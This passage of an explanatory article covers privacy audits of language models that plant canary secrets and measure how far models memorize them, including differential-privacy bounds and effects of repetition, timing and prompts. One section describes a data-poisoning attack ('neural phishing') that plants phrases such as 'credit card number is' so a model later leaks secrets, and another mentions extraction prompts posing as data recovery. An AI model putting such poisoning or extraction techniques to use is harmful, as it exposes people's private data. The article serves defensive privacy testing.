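Ordinary text has no label to falsify, so a tester has to make a text canary unusual through its tokens. The simplest way is to draw the tokens at random. Google used outlier canaries of this kind for PaLM 2, a language model it released in 2023. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google planted many thousands of them, each with a prefix of 50 random tokens and a secret of 50 more, and concluded that the model memorized little. *MADLAD-400* (2023),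 a multilingual text dataset, comes with 80,400 canaries that "share minimal resemblance to natural data". A quarter of them are fully random, and the rest begin with a random prefix that several canaries share.

Panda and colleagues doubt that planting random tokens in training data can show that a model leaks little. Such a test measures only how well the model memorizes random tokens, whereas researchers who extract text from finished models find whatever is easiest to extract. If other secrets are easier to memorize than random tokens, developers who rely on the test will understate the leakage.

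To look for easier ones, they appended a secret of a single token to each of 1,000 ordinary sentences and compared several ways of choosing it:

- The rarest tokens in the training data. Few other examples train the model to predict these, so a planted canary stands out.
- Rare pairs, in which the second token hardly ever follows the first. Both tokens can be fairly common, but the combination is not.
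- The token that the original model considers least likely after the sentence. This takes account of what the model learned in pre-training as well as the new data.
- New tokens, added to the model's vocabulary and used only in canaries. A language model stores a separate row of numbers for each token, and training mainly adjusts the rows of tokens it meets. The row for a new token stays as it was unless a canary containing it was in the training data.

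On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, these designs raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6%. New tokens did well on models of every size. Rare tokens and rare pairs did better on larger models.

The advantage of rare tokens over random ones shrinks as the secret gets longer. On the largest GPT-2, the attack detected 56.0% of canaries with one rare token and 42.8% of those with one random token. With eight tokens, it detected 59.0% and 55.6%. The gap probably narrows because eight random tokens in a row already make a string that occurs nowhere else.

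### Canaries optimized by gradient

A tester can also let a computer search for the best canary. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* does this for images, starting from two requirements: the model should have a low loss on the canary if it was planted and a high loss if it was held out. A clear photograph of a dog fails the second requirement because a good model recognises it without having been trained on it.

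The researchers combine the two requirements into one quantity to minimise:

φ = (total loss on planted canaries) − (total loss on held-out canaries).

The program starts with 1,000 images, plants a random half and trains a small model. Training is a long chain of calculations, so the program can work backwards through it to find the metagradient, which is how a tiny change to each pixel would have changed φ. It adjusts the pixels accordingly, then repeats the process with a new random half and a new starting point for training. Changing the half and the starting point each time favours images that work in any training run.

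The program optimized the canaries on a small model without privacy protection, but the canaries also worked on larger models trained with DP-SGD. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with a guarantee of ε = 8. The audits gave an average lower bound on ε of 1.48 with optimized canaries, 0.40 with mislabelled images and 0.06 with ordinary training images. For models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the bounds were 0.73, 0.23 and 0.41, respectively.

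Mislabelled images did worse than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, although they had been very good canaries there for Aerni and colleagues. The same happened in five of the eight comparisons at ε = 8 with this audit procedure. DP-SGD limits how much any one example can change the model, so the model may be unable to fit a wrong label.

At ε = 1, optimized canaries no longer had a consistent advantage, because the noise hid most of the signal from every type of canary. A simpler search, for images that would cause the largest updates in a substitute model, did better on CIFAR-10 and worse on Fashion-MNIST. Both searches rely on changing pixels by tiny amounts, and tokens can't be changed that way.

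### Text sampled at high temperature

Mitchell and colleagues looked for text canaries that are unusual enough to stand out but familiar enough for a model to learn. They had a language model write them at a high sampling temperature. Before the model picks each token, a temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With only two possible tokens, a temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25. With thousands of possible tokens, the unlikely ones gain a lot of probability.

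The researchers asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to write realistic internal emails from a large American energy company between 1998 and 2002. At a temperature of 0.8, it wrote a plausible message about a late delivery of propane. At 2.0, one email began in a businesslike way but turned into unrelated words in several languages. At 3.0, the text was nonsense almost from the start. As the temperature increases without limit, the tokens become completely random.

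The prompt describes only the general kind of data, so nobody has to read private emails to write the canaries, and developers can inspect the canaries freely. The researchers generated the canaries with a version of the model they then fine-tuned, so the text already partly resembled what that model would produce.

They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version on the Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries planted and 3,000 held out for each type. For comparison, they tried real Enron emails, random tokens, a rare token pair repeated 30 times, real opening words with a machine-written continuation, and a template filled with invented personal details. Membership inference detected high-temperature text most easily. In the reconstruction test, where the model must complete the last ten tokens, text generated at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 was reconstructed more successfully than any of the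 comparison types.

### Why the strangest canary is not always the best

The two attacks work best on different canaries. In membership inference, the attacker already has the whole text and adds up the increase in each token's log-probability. If fine-tuning raises a very surprising token from a probability of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the score rises by ln 100, or 4.6. But the model will almost certainly still rank another token first, so an attacker who asks it to complete the text will not see the right one. Raising a fairly predictable token from one third to two thirds adds only ln 2, or 0.7, but the model now prints that token. Reconstruction needs ten such successes in a row, so it works better on text that was fairly predictable before fine-tuning.

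A canary can be too strange even for membership inference. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, random tokens gave a weaker signal than text sampled at a temperature of 3 unless the training data contained each canary 30 times. The two kinds of text look similar to a person, but at a temperature of 3 each token still depends slightly on the ones before it.

How much a model can memorize also depends on how much of it the developer trains. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones, with more added at higher settings of a value called the rank. On the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the best temperature for membership inference was between 0.8 and 1.0 at rank 4, 1.5 at rank 16 and 2.0 at rank 64. When the researchers trained all the parameters, every canary type above a temperature of 1, including random tokens, reached the highest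 measurable score. A tester who planted only random tokens in a model fine-tuned at rank 4 could therefore find little memorization even though the model was memorizing ordinary emails. A trial run with several types of canary would reveal the problem.

### Auditing a guarantee of differential privacy

The definition of differential privacy limits how well any attack can tell whether a record was in the training data. Apply it to the event that the attack answers "present", and it becomes

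true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

Rearranging this gives a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

If an attack has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. An auditor can compute a second bound in the same way from the attack's "absent" answers and keep the larger of the two.

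The auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of trials. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack answers "present" for 300 of the models trained with it and 10 of the others. The measured rates, 30% and 1%, give an estimated ε of ln 30, or 3.4. To allow for chance, the auditor replaces 30% with its lower confidence limit, 27.2%, and 1% with its upper limit, 1.83%. At 95% confidence, ε is then at least 2.7. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that the upper limit matters most when the attack never answers "present" for a model trained without the canary. The measured ratio would then be infinite, which would make any training procedure look completely unsafe. In this example, the upper limit would be 0.37%, and ε would be at least 4.3.

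Canaries do not need to be realistic, because the guarantee covers every possible record in every possible dataset. If a developer claims that ε is 1 and an auditor uses a nonsense string to show that it is at least 2.7, the claim is false. Even new tokens are legitimate canaries. Panda and colleagues note that the guarantee for DP-SGD holds for any initial parameters, including those for tokens that the auditor has just added.

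False claims of this kind are easy to make by accident. The proof for DP-SGD usually assumes that the program picks each batch of examples by independent random draws, but most software shuffles the data and works through it in order. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the true ε can then be up to four times the calculated one.

A low bound does not confirm the guarantee, since the canaries or the attack may have been weak. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a guarantee of ε = 4 on two datasets, once with LoRA and once training all the parameters. The bounds at 95% confidence depended heavily on the secret:

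| Secret in the canary | Average lower bound on ε | Range over the four settings |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens | 0.97 | 0.74 to 1.24 |
| Rare token pairs | 0.54 | 0.13 to 1.29 |
| Rarest tokens | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.67 |
| Least likely token according to the model | 0.23 | 0 to 0.74 |
| Random tokens | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |

An auditor using only random tokens would have found almost no leakage from the same training procedure. New tokens worked best on average, but rare pairs gave the highest single bound.

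All of these bounds are well below 4, for several reasons. The auditor made 100 guesses per model, and even if all had been correct, they would have proved an ε of only 2.99 at 99% confidence. The proof also assumes the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model, but this auditor saw only the final one. The true ε may also be lower than the proof can establish.

Audits are also useful when a privacy guarantee is too weak to be meaningful. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Gemma 3 using DP-SGD with very little noise, and inserted each canary once. Only the machine-written canaries allowed an attack to beat the threshold of 75% true positives and 25% false positives. An auditor using any of the older types would have seen no cause for concern.

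### Worst-case and realistic users in one audit

*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) directly measured the gap between the worst case and realistic people. It audited Private Evolution, a method for producing artificial text that resembles users' private data without training a model on that data. A server publishes a bank of candidate texts. Each user's device finds the five candidates closest to each of the user's records and votes for them. The system caps each user's total influence, sums the votes and adds enough noise to hide even the most influential user. It keeps the candidates with the most votes, and a language model writes new ones for the next round.

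In the audit, a server that otherwise follows the rules tries to find out whether one known person is among the users. It replaces 64 of the 8,192 candidates with probes designed to attract that person's votes. In some tests, the person was a real Yelp or Twitter user, and the best probes were paraphrases of that user's own texts, chosen so that few other people would vote for them. In other tests, the person was an invented user whose records were random strings, and the probes were other random strings.

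The guarantee for one round was ε = 1.695. With real users, the best attack proved an ε of at least 0.56 on the Yelp reviews and 0.68 on the tweets. With random strings, the bounds were 1.11 and 1.09. Other people's reviews also add votes to a paraphrased restaurant review, which helps to hide the target. Nobody else votes for random strings, so only the added noise hides the target.

The gap depends on which bank of candidates the server uses. With a different bank, whose candidates resembled the users' texts more closely, the best bound for a real Twitter user rose to 0.93, compared with 1.06 for random strings. On Yelp, it fell to 0.46. Each figure is the highest among only five canaries, which in the natural-text attacks were randomly chosen users. Someone who writes in a rare language, or about a subject that nobody else mentions, might be much closer to the random strings than any of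 these users.

### Do such canaries exaggerate the risk?

A high score on canaries made of random tokens overstates the risk to the average patient, because no patient's letter consists of random tokens. On CIFAR-10, the rate for the most exposed image was about 25 times the rate for the whole dataset, and a developer would be wrong to present the higher rate as everyone's risk.

The higher rate may still apply to some people. The mislabelled canaries of Aerni and colleagues matched the rate for a photograph that was already in the dataset. The researchers also found mislabelled or ambiguous CIFAR-10 images with near-copies in the training data, the combination that defeats SELENA and that its inventors had thought unlikely. Aerni and colleagues avoided records that could exist only in theory, because developers of defences without guarantees promise protection only against realistic threats.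 They could check their canaries against the most vulnerable real record because they had 20,000 small models. For a large language model, the same check would take thousands of training runs.

The objection is stronger against new tokens, which no user could type. A successful attack on them refutes a guarantee that covers every record, but it does not show that any person is in danger. A developer who adds noise until even these canaries are undetectable may be giving up accuracy to protect records that cannot exist. That loss can be large. In one experiment by Panda and colleagues, training with ε = 4 raised the model's perplexity on new conversations from 16.1 to 22.5.

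Unrealistic canaries can also produce errors in the other direction, as random tokens do when a model is fine-tuned at a low rank. The hospital can guard against both errors by planting realistic letters and outliers in the same training run, each with its own held-out set, and reporting the two results separately. The letters show how well an attack works on records built to be typical, and the outliers show how much the training procedure can leak. Checking whether either result holds for real patients requires evidence beyond the canaries.

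## Repetition, timing and surrounding text

After writing the letters, the hospital has to decide how many copies of each to plant and where in the training data to put them. The same insurance number in the same letter can look safe in one test and fully exposed in another, depending on when the model trains on the letter, which other canaries it trains on, and what the attacker's prompt contains.

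### Copies and the size of the corpus

The Hubble models give unusually clean evidence on the effect of repetition because Wei and colleagues assigned the number of copies at random. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Both corpora contained the same planted texts, so a text with 16 copies made up five times as large a share of the smaller corpus. On nearly every test of the eight-billion-parameter models, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. The eight-billion-parameter models also memorized texts with fewer copies than the one-billion-parameter models did.

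Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a secret is relative to the whole corpus. If the relation were exactly proportional, four copies in a trial set of 10,000 letters would have the same effect as 40 copies in the full set of 100,000. Results from two corpus sizes can't establish exact proportionality, and a larger corpus also puts more text between copies. But a trial on a small sample will probably overstate leakage if the tester plants as many copies as in the full run.

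The number of copies needed to detect memorization also depends on the score. The eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus already had significantly lower loss on planted Wikipedia passages after four copies, but a test that required exact reproduction detected no difference until 16.

To study timing, the researchers trained six more models, each with one billion parameters, and planted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. Versions saved during training show that a model can memorize a text and then forget it if no more copies follow. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training. A tester who planted canaries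 only early in training would get a reassuring result that did not apply to real records that appear later.

### Early and late copies in fine-tuning

Schwarzschild and colleagues, at OpenAI, examined timing and several other choices in fine-tuning. Each of their training examples has an input, such as the rough draft of an email, and a response. The loss covers only the response, which the model learns to predict from the input. In a canary, the response includes a secret code and, unless stated otherwise, the input has a blank in place of the code.

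They used four tasks: rewriting emails, classifying bank customers' queries, answering questions about financial tables, and finding buttons and fields in screenshots. Apart from the email task, they chose tasks on which fine-tuning made a clear difference. Accuracy on the bank queries, for example, rose from 56% to more than 91%. Every copy of a canary replaced an ordinary example, so all runs for a task were equally long.

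More copies raised exposure in every task, but the number needed to reach the ceiling varied. With GPT-OSS-20B on the bank queries, median exposure was 3.95 after four copies and 8.90 after eight, and it reached the ceiling of 13.29 after 16. With Qwen3-14B on the financial questions, it was only 2.46 after 16 copies but reached the ceiling after 32. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the screenshots, it reached the ceiling after four copies.

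Exposure also depended on when the copies appeared in training. In the email task, the researchers planted 64 canaries eight times each in Qwen3-1.7B's training data. Moving all the copies from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80, which moved the typical code from about 1,000th place among the 10,000 candidates to about 90th. On the financial questions, they put half the canaries in the first quarter of training and half in the last, then trained a second model with the halves swapped. Over three repetitions of this experiment, 87 of 96 canaries had higher exposure when they came late.

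The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was constant in all these runs. Developers often lower it as training proceeds. A common choice is a cosine schedule:

learning rate at update t = ½ · (starting rate) · (1 + cos(πt/T)),

where T is the total number of updates. After 10% of training the rate is still 98% of its starting value, but after 90% it is only 2.4%. A canary near the end of such a run is recent, but the updates that include it barely change the model. On the bank queries, with eight copies of each canary, this reversed the effect of timing:

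| Position of the eight copies | Median exposure, constant rate | Median exposure, decaying rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The decaying rate started at twice the constant one, so the columns differed in more than the shape of the schedule. In one of the three repetitions with a decaying rate, canaries in the middle scored highest. The screenshot experiments are a better comparison because both schedules had the same peak rate. In all four models and every repetition, later copies again raised exposure under a constant rate and lowered it under a decaying one.

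Schwarzschild and colleagues planted each screenshot canary twice while the learning rate decayed. Exposure was higher when the copies were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 updates apart, wherever in training the second copy fell. This may be because a wider gap puts the first copy earlier in training, when the learning rate is higher.

### Other canaries in the same run

Testers often plant canaries at several repetition counts in one run to find out how many copies a model needs before it memorizes a secret. In fine-tuning, this can give the wrong answer. The bank canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary had four copies, but their median reached the ceiling of 13.29 when three quarters of the canaries had 16, 32 or 64 copies.

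The higher repetition counts also raised the total number of canary examples from 256 to 1,856, out of about 10,000 training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one canary on another. In the screenshot task, the researchers kept one group of canaries unchanged and added others that appeared eight or 16 times. Median exposure in the original group rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for canaries that appeared once, and from 9.97 to the ceiling of 14.29 for those that appeared twice. Adding canaries was therefore enough to change the original group's scores, but the total had again increased.

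In a further experiment that kept the total fixed, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on emails with two groups of 64 canaries, eight copies each. They measured exposure only for the first group, whose last copies appeared about 95% of the way through training, and varied the position of the second group. When the second group finished at about 90% rather than 99%, exposure rose for 86% of the measured canaries, with a median increase of 4.77. Without the second group, exposure was in between. Earlier canaries may have made later ones easier to memorize, or later ones may have partly overwritten earlier ones, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

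The extra canaries may teach the model the shared format. To check this, the researchers replaced the 64 repeated canaries with 512 different ones that appeared once each. Median exposure in the measured group was 1.16, compared with 7.21 alongside the repeated canaries and 1.91 with no extra canaries. Many examples of the format were therefore not enough to raise exposure, at least in this single training run. Until the cause is clear, a hospital that wants to know the effect of four copies should include a run in which no canary appears more than four times. Results from the Hubble models suggest that the problem is much smaller in pre-training.

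### Real records affect each other too

Interference also occurs with real personal data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They saved the model after every tenth of training and gave each version 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages.

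The attack could not extract some addresses just after the model had trained on them but could extract them later, even though the model had seen no further copies. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the extracted addresses. They became extractable mainly because of overlapping text, such as another address with the same first name. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 of these addresses, removed text with matching names from the training data used just before each one became extractable, and retrained the model from the previous saved version. All but 10 of the addresses were then no longer extractable.

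Retraining on different data would have made some of them disappear anyway. In a separate test with four such addresses, the researchers used new training data without checking for overlaps, and the addresses appeared in about 36% of trials. Only 6% survived the removal of matching names, so the names seem to matter, though four addresses are a small sample.

Adding addresses had a similar effect. The researchers trained ten models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses, keeping the earlier addresses in each larger set. With random sampling, the attack extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. It also extracted about 7.5 times as many of the original 10% once the other 90% were in the training data.

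Deleting some people's addresses from the training data can also expose other people's. When Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted and retrained the model, the same prompts produced addresses that had not come out before. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't account for the effect. The newly extracted addresses already had low perplexity in the first model, which suggests that they had been close to extraction.

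These results mean that if the hospital removes the letters that leaked and trains again, it needs to repeat the whole test. Its invented patients could also make real ones easier to extract if the two share first names or other details. The hospital can check for this by attacking some real letters in two models, one trained with the canaries and one without.

### Copying and recall

Whether the input shows the secret had the largest effect in the experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues. They trained some models with the code visible in the input and others with a blank in its place. The response was the same in both cases, so both kinds of model learned to write the code. The researchers then measured exposure with the code hidden from the input:

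| Task and model | Median exposure, code visible in training | Median exposure, code hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bank queries, GPT-OSS-20B | Below 1.2 after 64 copies | At the ceiling by 16 copies |
| Financial questions, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 after 512 copies | At the ceiling by 32 copies |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 copies | At the ceiling by 4 copies |

The exposures for visible codes are close to chance, so even hundreds of repetitions left no measurable trace. This is probably because a model can predict a visible code by copying it. If it gives each correct digit a probability of 99%, the loss is only 0.01 per digit, and training has almost nothing to correct. If the code is hidden, the model has to guess among ten digits, and the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, per digit. It can reduce this loss only by associating the code with the customer's name and the rest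 of the text.

A careless test doesn't distinguish copying from recall. If the tester gives the model the complete training input, including the code, models trained on visible codes write the right code every time, and the tester would report 100% recovery from models that had memorized nothing. If the tester instead hides those codes during the attack, the tester finds no leakage, even if the same models memorize secrets that their inputs don't contain.

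Replacing the code in the input with a different one shows whether a model is copying or recalling. If the training code was 2893 and the tester changes the input to 4175, a model that writes 4175 is copying, while one that writes 2893 is recalling the training example. The models trained on visible codes wrote the replacement every time on the bank queries and 91.2% of the time on the screenshots. The tester can then replace the code with a blank to find out whether the model also associates the original code with the customer. Researchers need all three prompts (original, replacement and blank) because a model that copies a visible code may still recall the original when the code is missing.

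Secrets can also appear in encoded form. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote the four-digit number in binary, which turns 2893 into 00101101001101. In another version, they kept the first digit, then added each later digit to the original digit before it and kept only the last digit of the sum. They then replaced each resulting digit with the name of a fruit. With apple for 0, cherry for 2 and kiwi for 7, 2893 becomes "cherry apple kiwi cherry". With enough copies, both encodings generally produced exposures between those for visible and hidden codes.

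The same pattern held for simple changes to the codes in screenshots. Reversing the characters left exposure between 1.2 and 1.9. Shifting every character four places along the alphabet or the digits raised it to 3.05, and combining this shift with a reversal of eight characters raised it to 8.76. Training on hidden codes, with the same four copies, gave an exposure of 14.29.

The models had mostly not learned to decode. After 64 copies, two Qwen3 models produced all 64 training codes when given the matching encoded version, but none of 256 new codes in binary and only four or five in fruit. They had learned some of the rule, since the first digit was usually right. When the researchers put one canary's encoded code into another canary's email, the models usually wrote the code that matched the encoding rather than the email. Similarly, a hospital's model might give a patient's insurance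 number to anyone who supplies the right case number but not to someone who knows only the patient's name, and a test that used only names would miss this.

Rephrasing the fixed sentence around a secret made little difference to memorization in *The Secret Sharer*, but adding the secret itself to the input can remove nearly all measurable memorization.

### Secrets that occur only in the input

Many fine-tuned models aren't trained to write the private details in their training data. For example, a model that sorts reports into categories trains on reports full of names, but the responses it learns to write contain only the categories. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues studied this case in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using artificial financial documents, pathology reports and 26,306 German hospital letters. For the letters, the model learned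 to write the follow-up plan, with any names in it masked.

The researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and let it continue. In an easier version, they also supplied the first letter of the name. They ran the same attacks on the original model before fine-tuning, which turned out to be essential. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attacks produced the following numbers of names, including repetitions:

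| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Financial documents, correct name | 3,402 | 3,601 |
| Hospital letters, correct name | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital letters, correct name, first letter supplied | 25 | 91 |
| Hospital letters, any name in the dataset, prompt posing as data recovery | 45,637 | 46,186 |

The original model produced nearly as many names from the financial documents (first column) as the 3,601 produced after fine-tuning, because artificial documents are full of predictable names such as John Doe. Without that comparison, the 3,601 names would look like a serious leak. In the last row, prompts that asked the model to "recover" a document produced many more names than the plain attack, but they worked almost equally well on a model that had never trained on the letters. Most of the increase therefore can't be due to fine-tuning, although Szep and colleagues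 conclude from it that the plain attack greatly underestimates memorization.

The rise from 25 to 91 is better evidence of memorization, though not strong. The average over five training runs was 46, and the 91 comes from only one of them. In that run, the model produced 15 distinct names both before and after fine-tuning, but produced them more often afterward. The training format may also have hidden some leakage. The follow-up plans contained placeholders instead of names, so the fine-tuned model wrote placeholders more than twice as often as before.

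Szep and colleagues also call a name's frequency in the hospital letters a poor predictor of how often they extracted it, since it explained less than 24% of the variation. In the randomised Hubble test, whose results seem to contradict this, frequent and rare texts were otherwise alike. In hospital letters, the most frequent names are often those of doctors in the heading, which don't help the model write a follow-up plan. The model memorised these names only when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. More copies of a given secret still make it easier to extract, but when two real names occur in different parts of the letter, their counts alone aren't enough to tell which is at greater risk.

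The hospital should therefore plant some secrets in the heading and others in the medical history, and compare them.

### What the attacker supplies

The first-letter test shows how much a small hint can help, and longer prompts help too. Szep and colleagues found that success rose sharply as the true context grew from 25 to 50 tokens, but little beyond that. In a planted letter, the 50 tokens before the insurance number might include the patient's name, birth date and address, which a relative or insurer might have but a stranger wouldn't.

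The direction of the question also matters. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs in which each speaker had a random username and made remarks that reflected a written description of a person. When they gave their models a username and asked which of ten descriptions fitted, the answers were close to random guessing. When they gave the description and asked for the username, the best attack on the eight-billion-parameter model was right for 34% of chats planted 64 times, against 10% by chance. A hospital should similarly test whether an attacker can get from a diagnosis to a name, as well as from a name to a diagnosis.

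Some attackers can add text to the training data as well as choose the prompt. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack called neural phishing, in which the attacker adds a few sentences that the model trains on before it reaches the secret. Anyone who publishes web pages can try this, as can an employee whose messages go into a company's fine-tuning set. Each added sentence, or poison, ends with a made-up number introduced by a phrase such as "credit card number is". The attacker doesn't know the secret but hopes the model will learn to memorize numbers that follow such phrases.

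They tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and the Enron emails. The secret was a 12-digit number that normally appeared twice. Without poison, they never extracted it. With 50 poison sentences on unrelated topics, they extracted all 12 digits in about 10% of runs, whereas a random guess has a one in a trillion chance of being right. Each rate comes from at least 100 training runs, with a new secret each time.

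Too many identical poisons made the model repeat the poison's own number. Adding the word "not", as in "credit card number is not", prevented this. Knowing the type of text around the secret helped much more. When the secret followed a short biography, poisons based on a biography of Alexander Hamilton raised the success rate to about 40%. Poisons with the exact text that preceded the secret succeeded about two thirds of the time with only 25 sentences. During the attack, however, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did better with prompts that randomly changed details such as the name, age and employer. The model had apparently learned to produce the number after many similar biographies, not just one exact text.

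The poison has to come before the secret in this attack, but it can come long before. When the researchers poisoned a model that was a third of the way through pre-training, then trained it on 10,000 batches of clean text before the secret appeared, the attack still succeeded about 30% of the time. The attacker has less time after the secret appears. After 1,000 further batches without it, the success rate was zero. In most tests, the researchers let the attacker try after every training step, which is more access than a real attacker would have.

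A canary test on clean data doesn't measure the risk from poisoning. If outsiders can add to the training data, the tester should train a second model with both poison and canaries and compare the two models' recall. The tester's own canaries may act as poison for one another, since they too are repeated texts with a number in a predictable place. This would fit the jump from 3.36 to 13.29 on the bank queries, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

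### Secrets that belong to one person

A thousand copies of a phrase can come from a thousand people or from one person who types it every day. Only the second case looks like a typical secret, such as a password or a home address. Researchers at Google examined the difference in 2020 while developing language models for phone keyboards. These models used federated learning, in which each phone trains on its own user's text and sends only its parameter changes to a server. The server averages the changes from many phones and sends out the updated model.

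Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, compared how components of federated learning affected memorization and found that grouping the data by user reduced it most. A plausible reason is that in ordinary training, 1,000 copies of a phrase are spread over many batches and repeatedly push the parameters towards it. If one user holds all the copies, they affect the model only when that user's phone takes part, and the server averages their effect with changes from other phones. Averaging over larger amounts of data reduced memorization further.

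*Mitigating Unintended Memorization in Language Models via Alternating Teaching* (2022) describes a canary test that varies repetition. The researchers chose 100 users in each of two speech datasets and gave each user a different phrase of five random words. They divided the phrases into four groups with different repetition counts, to represent people who use a private phrase rarely or often. The attack counted as successful if the whole phrase was among the 100 most likely continuations of its first word.

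Grouping also matters for differential privacy, because a guarantee for single records gives weaker protection to a person with many. If ε is 1 for one record, the same proof gives only ε = 20 for someone with 20 records. Google's *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) therefore uses a user-level guarantee, which limits how much the model can change if all of one person's data is added or removed. In experiments by Thakkar and colleagues, models trained with such a guarantee resisted memorizing unusual phrases even when these were inserted thousands of times across more than a hundred users.

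In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) used this approach for what they call the first next-word prediction model of its kind at consumer scale. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the model passed a canary extraction test and predicted words somewhat better than a simpler comparison model. The survey also notes that a formal guarantee requires the developer to know the number of users and to sample them uniformly at random, which is difficult with phones. In February 2022, Google deployed its first production model with a formal guarantee, a Spanish keyboard model trained with a different algorithm.

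Federated learning without such a guarantee doesn't solve the problem. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that large models trained this way can still complete other participants' text when given the beginning, and that fine-tuning with LoRA reduces this. Attackers can also use a person's whole collection of texts. Panda and colleagues' auditing paper cites an attack that tests whether any of a user's data was in the training set, which is a stronger threat than testing one text at a time.

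For the hospital, the user is the patient, so the hospital should assign whole patients to the planted or held-out group. All four letters about one invented person are then either in the training data or out of it. If the hospital assigned letters separately, many held-out letters would describe someone whose other letters were in the training data, and the control would no longer show the chance level.

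### What to vary and what to report

A tester can't try every combination of these choices, but changing the prompt takes comparatively little computation because it requires no new training. For every planted patient, the hospital can hide, supply or replace the insurance number, and can give the attacker anything from a name to the whole letter up to the secret. It can also run all these prompts on held-out patients and on the original model.

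Changes to the training data are more expensive. The main run should use the final model's learning-rate schedule and spread the planted letters through the training data as the real ones are, with the same number per patient. If the hospital can afford two more runs, one could plant only patients with few letters. The other could put all the planted letters at the beginning or end of training, whichever the schedule makes more dangerous; tests on a smaller model may show which in advance. If real inputs contain the secret, the planted ones should too, but a separate group with the secret hidden would show what the model can memorize when it can't copy the secret from the input.

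The report on the test has to describe these conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend stating what information the model had in training and during the attack, the learning-rate schedule, the number of updates, the position and spacing of the copies, and how much training followed the last one. The report should also give the size of the training set and how many times each of the other canaries was repeated. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) recommends comparing average exposures with those from random guessing and giving the lower bound on ε that the results imply.

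If the runs disagree, the hospital should report each result with its conditions instead of an average. Canaries copied eight times had a median exposure of 1.32, but the same canaries on the same schedule scored 8.76 when they came early in training. The lower figure alone would suggest that patients with eight letters are safe. Real patients' letters may fall anywhere in the run, so the hospital should plan for the higher figure.

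## Tests when only generated data is released

The hospital could fine-tune a language model on its discharge letters, have the model write 100,000 new letters about patients who don't exist, and publish only those letters while keeping the model private. Outsiders then couldn't prompt the model or compute its loss on a text.

Many people treat generated data as private by default. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, reviewed papers from three major conferences and found that those using generated data often mention privacy but seldom test it. They also warn that generated text can depend on the training records without copying any of them, so a search for reappearing secrets may find nothing. Canaries can help measure this dependence only if they influence what the model writes, and a model can memorize a canary that has no effect on its output.

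### Memorized but never generated

Suppose a canary consists of 50 random tokens, and the model has memorized it well enough to produce the last 49 from the first. An attacker with access to the model would detect this canary easily. But the canary will appear in a generated letter only if the model generates that first token, and most letters begin with something like "Dear Dr". If the chance is one in a million per letter, the canary has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 letters. Many generators also exclude the least likely tokens at every step, in which case the canary will almost certainly never appear in full.

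In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on a model with attacks on the text it generates. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, on about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. For each model, they prepared 1,000 canaries and planted a random half in its training data. Each fine-tuned model then generated as many texts as its training set contained.

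Their best attack on the generated text only counts words. It estimates the probability that word b follows word a as

Pr(b | a) = (occurrences of "a b" + 1) / (occurrences of a + V),

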